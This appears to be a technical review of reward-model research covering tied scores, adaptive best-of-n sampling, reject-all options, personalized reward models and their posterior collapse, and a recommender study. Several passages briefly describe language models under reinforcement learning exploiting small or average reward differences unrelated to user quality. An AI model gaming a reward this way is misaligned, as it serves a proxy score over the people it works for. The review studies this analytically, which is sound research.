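Some candidates should receive the same score because they are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward models often score such candidates differently. Its example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both are correct, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

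Viswanathan and colleagues measure discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets a clearly higher score. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get scores within a tolerance ε of each other.

A reward model can rank unequal answers perfectly and still have low specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels, and the score is the quality level plus an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A better answer always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost never tie. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, specificity is ε(2 − ε), and discriminative ability for neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2. Increasing ε raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and their average never exceeds 5/6. Grouping the scores by quality level would bring both to 100%.

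In practice, nobody knows where one level ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the groups in four steps:

1. Score each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The variation between these scores gives an estimate of their uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers, use the scores and their uncertainties to calculate the probability that the true scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
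3. Form groups in which this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair.
4. Replace the scores with whole numbers that give the rank of each group.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and the minimum probability is 80%. Suppose two scores differ by 6.9 and each has an uncertainty of 2. The difference then has an uncertainty of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The probability that it is below 10 is about 86%, so the two answers can share a group.

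These settings would not fix the Wimbledon example. Djokovic's and Farah's scores differ by 18, so the probability of a difference below 10 is less than 50%, however uncertain the scores are. Farah's and Sock's scores differ by 0.5, so they would probably share a group. The method would then separate two correct answers, Djokovic and Farah, and tie Farah with Sock, a wrong answer.

The researchers tested the method on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Each prompt has one or more acceptable answers and at least three wrong ones. The last column shows how often every acceptable answer scored above every wrong one.

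| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | All acceptable answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Grouping made equally good answers tie more often with all four models, but it also created ties between right and wrong answers. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the loss of discriminative ability as modest, which hardly fits the results for GRM. They did not measure best-of-n selection directly, and the drop in the last column exaggerates the harm to it, because a wrong answer that ties with the lowest-scoring acceptable one fails this test without changing which answer is selected.

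Merging scores does little to improve selection. If the top candidates are equally good, choosing among them at random doesn't affect quality. When their quality differs, a random choice discards any information in their original order, so merging improves the choice only if that order is worse than random. Merging can also add variety, so that a user who asks for a Wimbledon winner ten times doesn't get Djokovic every time.

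The stronger argument for grouping scores concerns training, where a language model can learn to exploit small score differences unrelated to quality. Viswanathan and colleagues compared training on grouped and original scores in 24 settings. Grouping clearly improved results in ten, and the other 14 showed no statistically significant loss, though in one of these, a mathematics test, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a training run failed. Razin and colleagues argue for high reward variance, but Viswanathan and colleagues reply that only variance between answers of different quality is useful.

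The argument for ties is weaker when the reward model is for one person. Viswanathan and colleagues define equal quality by people's average preferences, and they count differences due to personal context as artefacts. A general reward model should perhaps give a plain headline and a pun the same score, but a model for Ana should score the plain headline higher. Treating her preference as noise would remove what the model is meant to learn.

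### Sampling fewer candidates

If a pool's scores barely vary, further candidates are unlikely to raise the highest score by much. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation τ, a fifth candidate raises the expected maximum by 0.13τ. If a candidate must raise the expected maximum by more than 0.01 points to justify sampling it, the fifth is worth sampling only if τ is above about 0.075. The standard deviation of Ana's headline scores in the first table of the report is well above this threshold, but Ben's scores are nearly constant and fall below it.

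*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a stopping rule that doesn't require τ in advance. The system first samples three candidates and estimates the mean μ and spread σ of the scores. It then calculates how many σ the best score z lies above the mean, (z − μ)/σ. A precomputed table converts this into the highest cost per candidate, in units of σ, at which further sampling is worthwhile. If this value exceeds c/σ, where c is the actual cost per candidate, the system samples another candidate and updates its estimates. Otherwise it stops. It also stops when it reaches a fixed maximum, such as 32 candidates.

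A small spread σ makes c/σ large, so sampling stops early. With c = 0.01, the ratio is 0.04 for a spread of 0.27 and 20 for a spread of 0.0005. The system would therefore normally stop after three candidates on prompts with near-constant scores.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the method retained most of the benefit of best-of-32:

| Task | One answer | Best-of-32 | BEACON | Average candidates with BEACON |
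|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |

It kept about 90% of the gain in mathematics and 81% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, with less than a quarter of the candidates. A smaller language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, needed about 15 candidates on average.

The rule assumes that a small spread means there is little to gain. In the earlier example, Ben's scores spanned only 0.0012 but still put the pun first. A larger pool could have given him a better pun, but BEACON would have stopped sampling. Multiplying those scores by 1,000 would make the system continue. The cost c therefore has to match the scale of each reward model's scores, and possibly of each user's.

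*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) also weighs the compute needed for each new candidate against an uncertain gain in score. Its stopping rule achieved the same average score as fixed best-of-n while generating 15% to 35% fewer candidates. The scores came from the reward model, so the result doesn't show that users would like the answers equally well.

Another approach is to sample fewer candidates for some prompts and more for others. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) samples a few candidates for every prompt in a batch and estimates each prompt's distribution of scores. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected increase in its highest score, so prompts with near-constant scores get few of them.

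They illustrate the benefit with two prompts, one on which a candidate succeeds with probability 0.95 and one on which it succeeds with probability 0.05. Sampling 25 candidates for each prompt produces at least one success on an average of 1.72 prompts. Sampling ten for each first, then giving the remaining thirty to whichever prompt still lacks a success, raises the average to 1.87. In tests with 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the method outperformed an equal split of the same budget and was competitive with an equal split of a 20% larger budget.

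Sampling candidates one at a time can make users wait much longer than generating them all in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches. After the first, their system samples a second only if the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation and delay. In simulations that ignored delay, it matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer candidates.

This method doesn't reduce sampling specifically for near-constant scores, because it converts each score to its rank among the possible answers to the prompt. Using ranks avoids BEACON's problem with scale, but it also gives an improvement from the 90th to the 95th percentile the same value on every prompt, even if the answers are practically identical.

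### An option to reject every candidate

Equal scores can mean that all the candidates are good or that all are bad. An ordinary pairwise reward model can't reliably distinguish these cases, because its training doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses this by letting annotators reject all the answers, a choice economists call an outside option.

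They fix the score of the outside option at zero. If the candidates have scores R₁, …, R_J, the probability that the annotator chooses candidate i is

exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)).

The 1 in the denominator is the outside option's term, since exp(0) = 1. An annotator has a 6% chance of rejecting both headlines if each scores 2, and a 79% chance if each scores −2. The two scores are equal in both cases, but the model now distinguishes two acceptable headlines from two unacceptable ones. A score above zero means that an annotator is more likely to choose the answer than to reject it when it is the only one available.

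At selection time, the system splits its budget of candidate answers into batches, for example two batches of 16. After each batch, it returns the highest-scoring answer so far if that answer's score passes a threshold. If no answer passes after the last batch, the system can decline to answer or refer the user to a person.

The threshold has to rise with the number of candidates because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer with a score that is too high. If 2% of the answers to a hard prompt score above zero, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 28%. Rho and Lee therefore choose the threshold τ for n candidates so that

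F(τ)ⁿ = F(0),

where F(τ) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score at or below τ. This keeps the chance that the highest score passes the same for a pool of n as for one answer with a threshold of zero. In their experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four candidates to 0.75 for 32.

The experiment was small. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and an answer counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. The classifier's ratings, with random noise added, also simulated the annotators' choices. With ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model approved rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32. Two batches of 16 with the adjusted threshold reduced this number to 63. The average quality score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

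The guardrail probably also rejected many good answers. Rho and Lee report that 88.0% of the approved answers were acceptable with ordinary best-of-32 and 94.3% with the adjusted threshold. Together with the counts of unacceptable answers, these percentages imply that the number of good answers approved fell from about 1,540 to 1,040. (Both figures exceed the 1,000 test prompts that the paper describes, so at least one of the reported numbers needs correcting.)

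With the threshold fixed at zero, the system instead returns the first batch's best answer as soon as it seems acceptable. This made generation over 22% faster on average but gave less protection against bad answers.

Some data from real annotators already exist. Rho and Lee note that annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both answers as invalid, but that the dataset's creators excluded those cases during preprocessing.

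## Reward models that give every user the same ranking

Two answers can also tie because people disagree about them. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the plain tram headline A and 30% prefer the pun C. The score gap that best fits their choices in a global reward model is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of A. Best-of-n selection then returns A to everyone, including the 30% who would have chosen C. If readers were split 50/50, the gap would be zero, even if every reader preferred one headline to the other.

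| Share who prefer A | Score gap | Headline returned | Users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | A | 90% |
| 70% | 0.85 | A | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | A or C | 50% |

Real training data rarely split exactly evenly. With 1,000 comparisons from an evenly divided population, the fitted gap has a standard error of about 0.06, so one headline ends up slightly ahead by chance, and best-of-n returns it every time. The network uses the same weights for all prompts, so if its training data happened to favour plain headlines slightly, Ben might never get a pun for any article.

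Pooling can also hide a good compromise. Suppose half the readers would rate headlines A, D and C at 5, 4 and 1, while the other half would rate them at 1, 4 and 5. If everyone always chooses the headline they rate higher, every pair splits 50/50 and all three headlines tie. A model trained on the ratings would give D the highest score, with an average of 4 against 3 for the others. Comparisons lose this information because they don't record that every reader likes D almost as much as their favourite. (If people choose less consistently, some of it survives, because they pick D over a headline they dislike more reliably than they pick their favourite over D.)

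The pooled choices look the same whether two camps hold firm opinions or everyone chooses at random. A developer needs to know which choices came from the same person to tell these cases apart. Someone who chooses at random will favour puns in about half of their comparisons, while Ben will favour them in nearly all of his.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use this information to build one reward model that adapts to each user. It works as follows:

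1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons, with the chosen and rejected answers marked. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each entry of a latent vector z, which represents the user's taste.
3. The system draws z from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. A decoder network receives z and the embedding of a new answer, and outputs the score r(x, y, z).

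Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, winner, z) − r(x, loser, z)) + β·KL,

where σ(·) is the sigmoid function. The KL term measures how far the user's distribution for z is from a common prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the entries of z. An entry with mean 2 and variance 1 costs 2β, and an entry that matches the prior costs nothing. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users.

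Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In a maze task where two groups wanted a robot to go to different places, the pooled reward model averaged their preferences, and the robot went somewhere neither group wanted. For text, they simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One type of user always chose the more helpful answer, and another always chose the more honest one. They removed pairs of answers on which all the types agreed or were undecided, because such pairs give no information about the user.

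| Base model and users | Pooled model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, two types (one run) | 47.2% | 76.4% |

With two types of user, the pooled model does no better than chance, as expected from the even split in the headline example. Agreement between users can hide this failure, as in an easier dataset called Pets, where the two types agree on the best and worst pet but disagree about the two in between. The pooled model predicted 94.9% of all choices correctly, but only 63.3% when the test contained just the choices on which the types disagree.

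The researchers also flipped some of the labels in the comparisons given to the encoder. Their method still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the labels were flipped, but when half were flipped, the comparisons carried no information about the user and the advantage disappeared. This shows that the decoder had been using the latent vector.

### How the decoder comes to ignore the user

This doesn't always happen. In some experiments by Kim and Kim, the same method suffered posterior collapse, the failure mentioned earlier in which a reward model ignores the user. The collapse can develop in a few steps:

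1. Early in training, the encoder's outputs are close to random, so z says little about whether the user is Ana or Ben.
2. The decoder also receives the full prompt and answer. It can already reduce its loss by learning what most users like, such as correct spelling.
3. Because z mostly adds noise to the scores, training lowers the decoder's dependence on it.
4. Once changes in z barely affect the scores, the preference loss no longer gives the encoder much reason to separate Ana from Ben.
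5. The KL penalty then has little opposition. It pulls every user's distribution towards the same prior, until z is only noise.

The model's scores are now effectively those of a pooled Bradley-Terry model. Kim and Kim observed the last steps directly. The encoder's means and variances carried some signal at first, then drifted to the prior's values, and replacing z with random noise made almost no difference to the predicted choices.

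The penalty alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. Suppose two equally large groups of users disagree on one comparison in ten. A pooled model has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on these comparisons. If using z could reduce it to 0.1, the average loss over all comparisons would fall by about 0.06. Placing the groups at −2 and 2 on one entry of z would raise the penalty by 2β. With Kim and Kim's usual β of 0.000003, the reduction in loss is about 10,000 times the added penalty. In this example, a model that ignores the user is far from the lowest possible loss, so training must have got stuck.

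In their experiments with two types of user, the vector collapsed under the weakest penalty they tried, a β of 0.0000003, but not under one ten times stronger. This happened with both base models, so weakening the penalty does not reliably prevent collapse.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, people's choices are noisy and hard to compress into a vector, which makes the encoder unstable and leads the decoder to rely on it less. Second, the decoder can already predict many choices from the prompt and answer alone. The second cause could help explain why Poddar and colleagues got better results. With only disputed pairs in the data, a decoder that ignores the user can hardly reduce its loss. Kim and Kim's data probably contained many pairs that users agreed on, since their pooled model reached 62% with two types. However, the base models also differed, and neither paper tests this explanation.

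Kim and Kim also mention sparse preference data as a condition for collapse, but one of their tests doesn't fit this. With four types of user and the usual number of comparisons, up to eight per user, no entry of the vector varied meaningfully between users. With two to four comparisons per user, 31% of the entries did. Accuracy stayed at the pooled model's level in both cases.

### Swap-guided preference learning

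Kim and Kim detect the failure with a swap test. They exchange the chosen and rejected answers in every one of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste. If the encoder represents taste, its output should change. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model passed this test on Pets. The swap reversed the signs of the encoder's means and left the variances almost unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the swap changed neither the means nor the variances, so the encoder gave opposite users the same description.

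Their method, swap-guided preference learning, makes three changes:

- **A guidance loss.** This adds a penalty of ½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)), where the cosine is 1 if the two mean vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The penalty is therefore 1 for an encoder that ignores which answer the user chose and 0 for one that reverses its output. A smaller term encourages the variances to stay the same.
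- **A more flexible distribution for z.** A normal distribution has one peak, which makes it hard to represent several kinds of user. Two further transformations shift and rescale z into a more complex shape. The encoder also outputs a context vector c, which the method splits into ½(c − c_swap), the part that reverses under the swap, and ½(c + c_swap), the part that does not. The reversing part controls only the shifts, and the other part controls only the rescaling.
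- **Adaptive conditioning.** The decoder uses z to multiply and shift the entries of the answer's embedding.

The multiplication matters because a user's vector can otherwise change the scores without changing their order. In a linear decoder with score w·e + v·z, where e is the answer's embedding and z is the user's vector, v·z is the same for every candidate. It would raise all of Ana's scores by 0.10, as in the third tram table, without changing their ranking. Multiplying the entries of e by amounts that depend on z lets playfulness count for more with Ben than with Ana. The original decoder isn't linear, so it could also learn such interactions, but its structure doesn't encourage them.

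The table shows how often each method scored the user's preferred answer higher. One of the vector's 1,024 entries is active if its mean varies between users by more than a small threshold.

| Base model | Method | Pets | Two types | Four types | Active entries, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pooled | 57.5% | 62.3% | 57.1% | none to measure |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Variational | 99.7% | 62.4% | 57.0% | 0% |
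| Llama 3.2 3B | Swap-guided | 100% | 63.3% | 61.6% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pooled | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% | none to measure |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Variational | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swap-guided | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types of user, the swap-guided method gained 4 to 5 percentage points over the pooled model. With two types, it gained only about 1 point. The gain could be much larger on pairs where the two types disagree, because the average also includes pairs on which they agree, but Kim and Kim don't report the disputed pairs separately.

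Active entries don't guarantee a personal ranking. With two types of user, about 90% of the original method's entries were active at the same setting, yet its accuracy matched the pooled model's. The encoder's output differed between users, but the decoder didn't usefully distinguish between them. Removing the guidance loss from the swap-guided method with the 3-billion-parameter model left 79% of entries active, but accuracy with four types of user fell from 61.6% to 58.5%.

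The guidance loss mattered much less for the larger model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 62.1%. The flexible distribution mattered far more there, since removing it alone lowered accuracy to 56.9%. Adaptive conditioning made the method more robust to wrong labels. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels for the smaller model, accuracy was 61.4% with adaptive conditioning and 58.1% without it.

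Kim and Kim measured preference accuracy and active entries, but not best-of-n selection. Under the normal approximation used earlier for pairs and correlations, a rise in accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6% corresponds to a rise in recovery from about 22% to 36%. Results in real selection could differ considerably, because the candidates in a best-of-n pool usually come from one language model and are more alike than the answers in UltraFeedback. The users were also simulated, and the model only had to identify which of a few types each user belonged to. With two to four comparisons per user, its lead over the pooled model shrank to 1.2 points.

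### How different the users have to be

Other personal reward models give each user their own head on shared features. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when the choices of many users are enough to find each user's best answer. The true score for user i is again λᵢ·φ(x, y), a sum of the features weighted by λᵢ.

The analysis doesn't require the exact features and weights, which can't be recovered from choices alone. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the scores unchanged.

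A sufficient condition is that the users' weights cover every direction in the feature space. Formally, the matrix G, the average of λᵢλᵢᵀ over users, must have only positive eigenvalues. Suppose the features are playfulness and brevity:

| Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Eigenvalues of G | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 8 and 2 | Met |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 5 and 0 | Not met |

In the second row, Ben cares twice as much as Ana about both features, but they rank all headlines identically. Their choices depend only on the sum of playfulness and brevity. A model could replace both features with their average and fit the data just as well. No weights on these learned features could then represent a new user who wants playful but long headlines. Meeting the condition requires at least as many users as features, and their tastes have to differ in direction, not just in strength.

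Kang's weaker condition covers only differences in the features that could change the best answer. If it holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favouring high-scoring answers has bounded regret. Regret is the total reward users lose over all rounds when the model's top answer isn't their best one, and it is bounded if it never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the system runs.

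Kang also claims that the weaker condition is necessary, and that without it regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the theorem's other assumptions seem to guarantee the condition. The condition fails only if two possible models have almost identical weights and scores for every user but recommend different answers. Kang assumes that in every possible model, each user's best answer outscores the next best by at least some fixed gap. Two models whose scores differ by less than half that gap must recommend the same answer, so the condition apparently can't fail. Kang's result for a fixed dataset fits this reading, because it gives a similar guarantee from the same assumptions without a diversity condition.

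The simulations don't answer this question because none of them tests insufficient diversity. In one, the learner served ten simulated users with ten features for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. In PRISM, each person gave only a few dozen ratings. Regret levelled off in all three runs of the simulation, although in one run the learner still made a mistake after 379,000 rounds.

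### A recommender trained on the shared part of the score

A reward model can rank items differently for each user and still produce a system that treats users much alike. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend products from Amazon's beauty and sports categories. They used reinforcement learning to train the language models to recommend products that scored highly under a separate model, which predicts what a customer will want next from the purchasing patterns of many customers.

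The researchers split the score for user u and product i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i).

Here m(i) is the product's average score across users, and ε(u, i) is this user's score minus that average. They then trained language models on the full score and on each part separately. The table shows how many products came first in at least one user's recommendations, for 15,750 beauty customers and 19,679 sports customers. The language model named each product either with a series of tokens based on its description or with a single token of its own.

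| Training reward | Beauty, series | Sports, series | Beauty, single | Sports, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 | 857 | 463 |
| Full score | 837 | 169 | 544 | 168 |
| Average part m(i) only | 32 | 15 | 346 | 130 |
| Personal part ε(u, i) only | 1,830 | 699 | 829 | 266 |
| Personal part, rescaled | 1,915 | 1,652 | 874 | 366 |

Training on the full score reduced the variety in every case, and training on the average part reduced it much further. In the beauty experiment with token series, doubling the weight of the average part cut the number from 837 to 358. Random rewards left it at 1,313, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the reduction. The pattern also held with three other scoring models.

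The change barely affected the usual accuracy measure. In the same beauty experiment, the share of customers whose next purchase was among their top ten recommendations fell from 8.5% to 8.4%. But among customers who went on to buy moderately popular products, that share fell in all four experiments, by 9% to 56% of its original value.

The scoring model itself did distinguish between users. When the researchers used it to rank the whole catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different beauty products first. Direct ranking is best-of-n selection with every product in the pool, so selection preserved the personal differences that training lost. Training likely lost them because a product with a high average score earns a good reward for almost any customer, so the language model can learn to recommend it without learning anything about the customer. The personal part of the score, by contrast, rewards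 a product for some customers and penalises it for others.

Subtracting m(i) from each score is therefore a simple correction for training. The correction in the last row of the table also divides the result by the product's standard deviation across users, with a lower limit to avoid dividing by very small numbers. Neither correction requires retraining the scoring model.

The same subtraction can reveal when a reward model for text gives every user the same ranking. In the third tram table, the average scores of the four headlines are 0.77, 0.36, 0.15 and 0.58. Subtracting them leaves Ana with 0.05 for every headline and Ben with −0.05 for every headline, so the scores contain no personal ranking. Selecting by the personal part alone would be risky, because everyone dislikes a headline with a spelling mistake and subtracting the average would remove that penalty. In the recommender study,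 the subtraction lowered accuracy slightly in one of the four experiments and raised it in the other three.

### Exchanging the users

A developer can check directly whether a personal reward model affects best-of-n selection:

1. Generate a candidate pool for each prompt and keep it fixed.
2. Score the pool with the user's own input, which may be a set of comparisons, a written profile, a latent vector or a user head. Record the selected candidate.
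3. Replace that input with another user's, leaving the prompt and candidates unchanged, and select again.
4. Count how often the selected candidate changes.

If changing the user never changes the result, the reward model isn't personalizing its choices on these prompts. No changes on 300 independent prompts would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of change is below about 1%. The candidates have to be the same for every user because many systems also put the user's history into the prompt that generates them. New candidates for each user could make the output look personalized even if the reward model contributed nothing.

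Swapping one user for another should sometimes make no difference, since two people can have the same taste. Kim and Kim's imaginary opposite user is a useful additional test. If Ben still gets the same headline after all his recorded choices are reversed, similar taste can't explain it.

Frequent changes in selection don't prove success either. Random scores would change the selection in 75% of cases with four candidates and in 97% with thirty. A model that draws z at random can also change its selection when its input stays the same. The developer should therefore repeat the selection with the same user's input, and again with a different sample of that user's comparisons. If exchanging users changes 30% of the selections but a new sample of Ben's comparisons changes 28%, the changes mostly reflect which comparisons the model happened to receive.

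User ratings can show whether the changes help. For each prompt where the selection changed, Ben rates both headlines without knowing which one the model chose using his own personal information. If he likes them equally well on average, that information isn't improving his results, however often it changes them.

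## Changing the training loss and the regularisation

Swap-guided preference learning adds a term to the training loss so that a shared model responds to the user. Zhang and He changed the loss of their per-user models to prevent near-constant scores and inverted rankings. The changed models also predict how uncertain each score is. The change lowered the average collapse rate across the five writing tasks from 15% to 0% and the average inversion rate from 25% to 6%. However, the same loss has made predictions flatter in other settings, so it is unclear why it worked here.

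### A score with a predicted variance

The plain per-user model has one output, the predicted label μ. The new model also has a variance head, which predicts a variance σ² for the same candidate. Both outputs come from small networks that read the average of the language model's internal states over all tokens. (When Zhang and He used only the last token's state, as many reward models do, selection on headlines was worse than random choice.)

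For a candidate with label y, the Gaussian loss is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but raises the first term. If the error is 0.2, the loss is −0.30 at σ² = 0.01, −1.11 at σ² = 0.04 and −0.61 at σ² = 0.25. The loss is lowest when σ² = (y − μ)², which is 0.04 here.

The gradient with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so a candidate with a high predicted variance has less influence on μ. The gradient of squared error is 2(μ − y), which weights all candidates equally.

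Zhang and He add a margin term to improve the ranking of good candidates. For two candidates with labels yᵢ > yⱼ, it is

max(0, m − (μᵢ − μⱼ)), with m = 0.02.

The term is zero once the better candidate leads by at least 0.02. At selection time, the system returns the candidate with the highest μ and does not use σ².

The table compares the plain per-user model with the variance-head model. The slope is again the share of the oracle's gain that the formula predicts. The last two columns give the variance-head model's recovery at n = 30 with the two alternative prompts for generating candidates.

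| Task | Inversion rate | Slope | Recovery, persona | Recovery, persona and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 33% → 8% | 0.09 → 0.47 | 55% | 71% |
| Titles | 37% → 22% | 0.09 → 0.31 | 51% | 60% |
| Abstracts | 17% → 1% | 0.36 → 0.75 | 63% | 69% |
| Posts | 20% → 1% | 0.22 → 0.77 | 65% | 71% |
| Reviews | 19% → 0% | 0.16 → 0.76 | 76% | 84% |

The plain models collapsed for about 18 of the 120 users and the variance-head models for none. That difference is too large to be chance, though the differences within single tasks could be. The correlation used to calculate the collapse rate is probably higher when a model recognises easy prompts, but the slopes depend on within-prompt correlations and rose on every task.

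Zhang and He write that the model closes between 51% and 84% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. Those figures match the lowest and highest values for the alternative prompts. In the main experiment, the model closed about 50% of the gap on headlines and, judging by the slope, only about 31% on titles.

The headlines also improved on similarity in meaning to the user's own headline, a measure the models were not trained on. They scored 0.392, compared with 0.372 for a random choice and 0.410 for the oracle that selects by ROUGE. The plain per-user model had scored below random choice.

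### Why the variance does not help selection

Zhang and He also tried using the predicted variance to choose among 30 headlines:

| Selection rule | ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Highest μ | 0.179 |
| Highest μ − σ | 0.175 |
| Highest μ − 2σ | 0.169 |
| Highest μ + σ | 0.178 |
| Highest μ + 2σ | 0.174 |
| Drop the 30% with the highest variance, then highest μ | 0.168 |
| Highest μ/σ | 0.157 |

No selection rule beat choosing the candidate with the highest μ. The paper suggests that the variance is poorly calibrated, although elsewhere it cites the variance's rank correlation of 0.73 with the prediction error as evidence of good calibration. An accurate variance would be consistent with both the correlation and the failure of the other rules. If μ correctly gives each candidate's expected quality, no rule that also uses σ can choose better on average.

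The high-variance candidates even seem to have been better than average. Dropping the 30% of candidates with the highest variance leaves about 21, and the best of those by μ scored 0.168, while choosing by μ from 20 random candidates gave 0.174. One likely reason is that ROUGE cannot fall below zero. If a headline's expected score is near zero, its actual score has little room to vary, while a promising headline may match the user's wording closely or miss it.

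### Which part of the loss helped

Zhang and He trained headline models with four losses to separate the effects of the Gaussian loss and the margin term. Recovery in the last column uses the random and oracle scores from the main experiment.

| Loss | Overall correlation | ROUGE, n = 30 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.790 | 0.139 | 10% |
| Squared error and margin term | 0.790 | 0.139 | 10% |
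| Gaussian loss | 0.916 | 0.156 | 27% |
| Gaussian loss and margin term | 0.916 | 0.179 | 50% |

The Gaussian loss alone added 0.017 to ROUGE, and the margin term then added another 0.023. The paper calls the Gaussian loss the primary contributor, although the margin term added more. In support of the paper's claim, the margin term had no effect with squared error, so the full gain of 0.040 needed both.

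The margin term was weaker relative to the Gaussian loss than to squared error. For a prediction that misses by 0.1, squared error gives a gradient of 0.2, and the Gaussian loss with σ = 0.1 gives 0.1/0.01 = 10. A pair that violates the margin adds a gradient of 1 to each of its two scores under either loss, so at the same weight the margin term is relatively about 50 times weaker with the Gaussian loss. A fair test would tune the weight separately for each loss.

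The margin term's large effect on headlines is also surprising, because under the training settings it applies only when both labels exceed 0.5, and a random headline averages 0.13. The formula in the main text requires only the better label to pass the threshold, which would include many more pairs. Neither version explicitly restricts pairs to candidates for the same prompt, so some pairs may have taught the model about the difficulty of prompts.

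The main models also differed in their training settings:

| Setting | Plain per-user model | Variance-head model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, output networks | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Learning rate, adapter | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 10 | Up to 15 |
| Early stopping | No | Yes |

With 2,400 training candidates, the plain model makes 1,500 updates and the variance-head model up to 4,500. Zhang and He say they kept the architecture fixed when they compared the four losses, but they do not mention these settings. The squared-error results match the plain model's to three decimals, so they may come from the same runs.

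Early stopping needs data for monitoring progress, and the paper describes only a training split and an evaluation split. If the evaluation split was used to choose when to stop training, only the variance-head model benefited.

The paper lists 100 evaluation prompts per user, but 20% of a user's prompts is only about 80 for titles and 71 for posts. The 100 may be a maximum. But if candidates for the same prompt appeared in both the training and evaluation sets, the training labels would have revealed which words the user's hidden text contains. That could help explain correlations as high as 0.98, and a model with more updates would have had more opportunity to learn those words.

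### Narrow labels make the gradient larger

According to Zhang and He, when a user's labels are close together, squared error pulls every prediction towards their average. With the Gaussian loss, they say, the model raises σ² for such a user, which weakens the gradient, so the predictions keep their variation and do not collapse.

Their own equations point the other way. The variance settles at the squared error (y − μ)², so the gradient becomes 1/(μ − y), which grows as the error shrinks. A user with narrow labels has small errors even if the model predicts the average every time. Compare two users for whom it does so:

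| Standard deviation of labels | Typical error | Gradient, squared error | Predicted σ² | Gradient, Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 5 |

With squared error, the user with narrow labels has a smaller gradient than the other user, but with the Gaussian loss that user's gradient is four times the other's. So if the Gaussian loss helped users with narrow labels, it didn't do so by weakening their gradients.

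A larger gradient is not a convincing explanation either, because Zhang and He trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Each user's model was trained separately, so multiplying all of a user's gradients by 10 changes the updates very little. How the loss weights one of Ben's headlines against another can still matter, as can its strength relative to the margin term.

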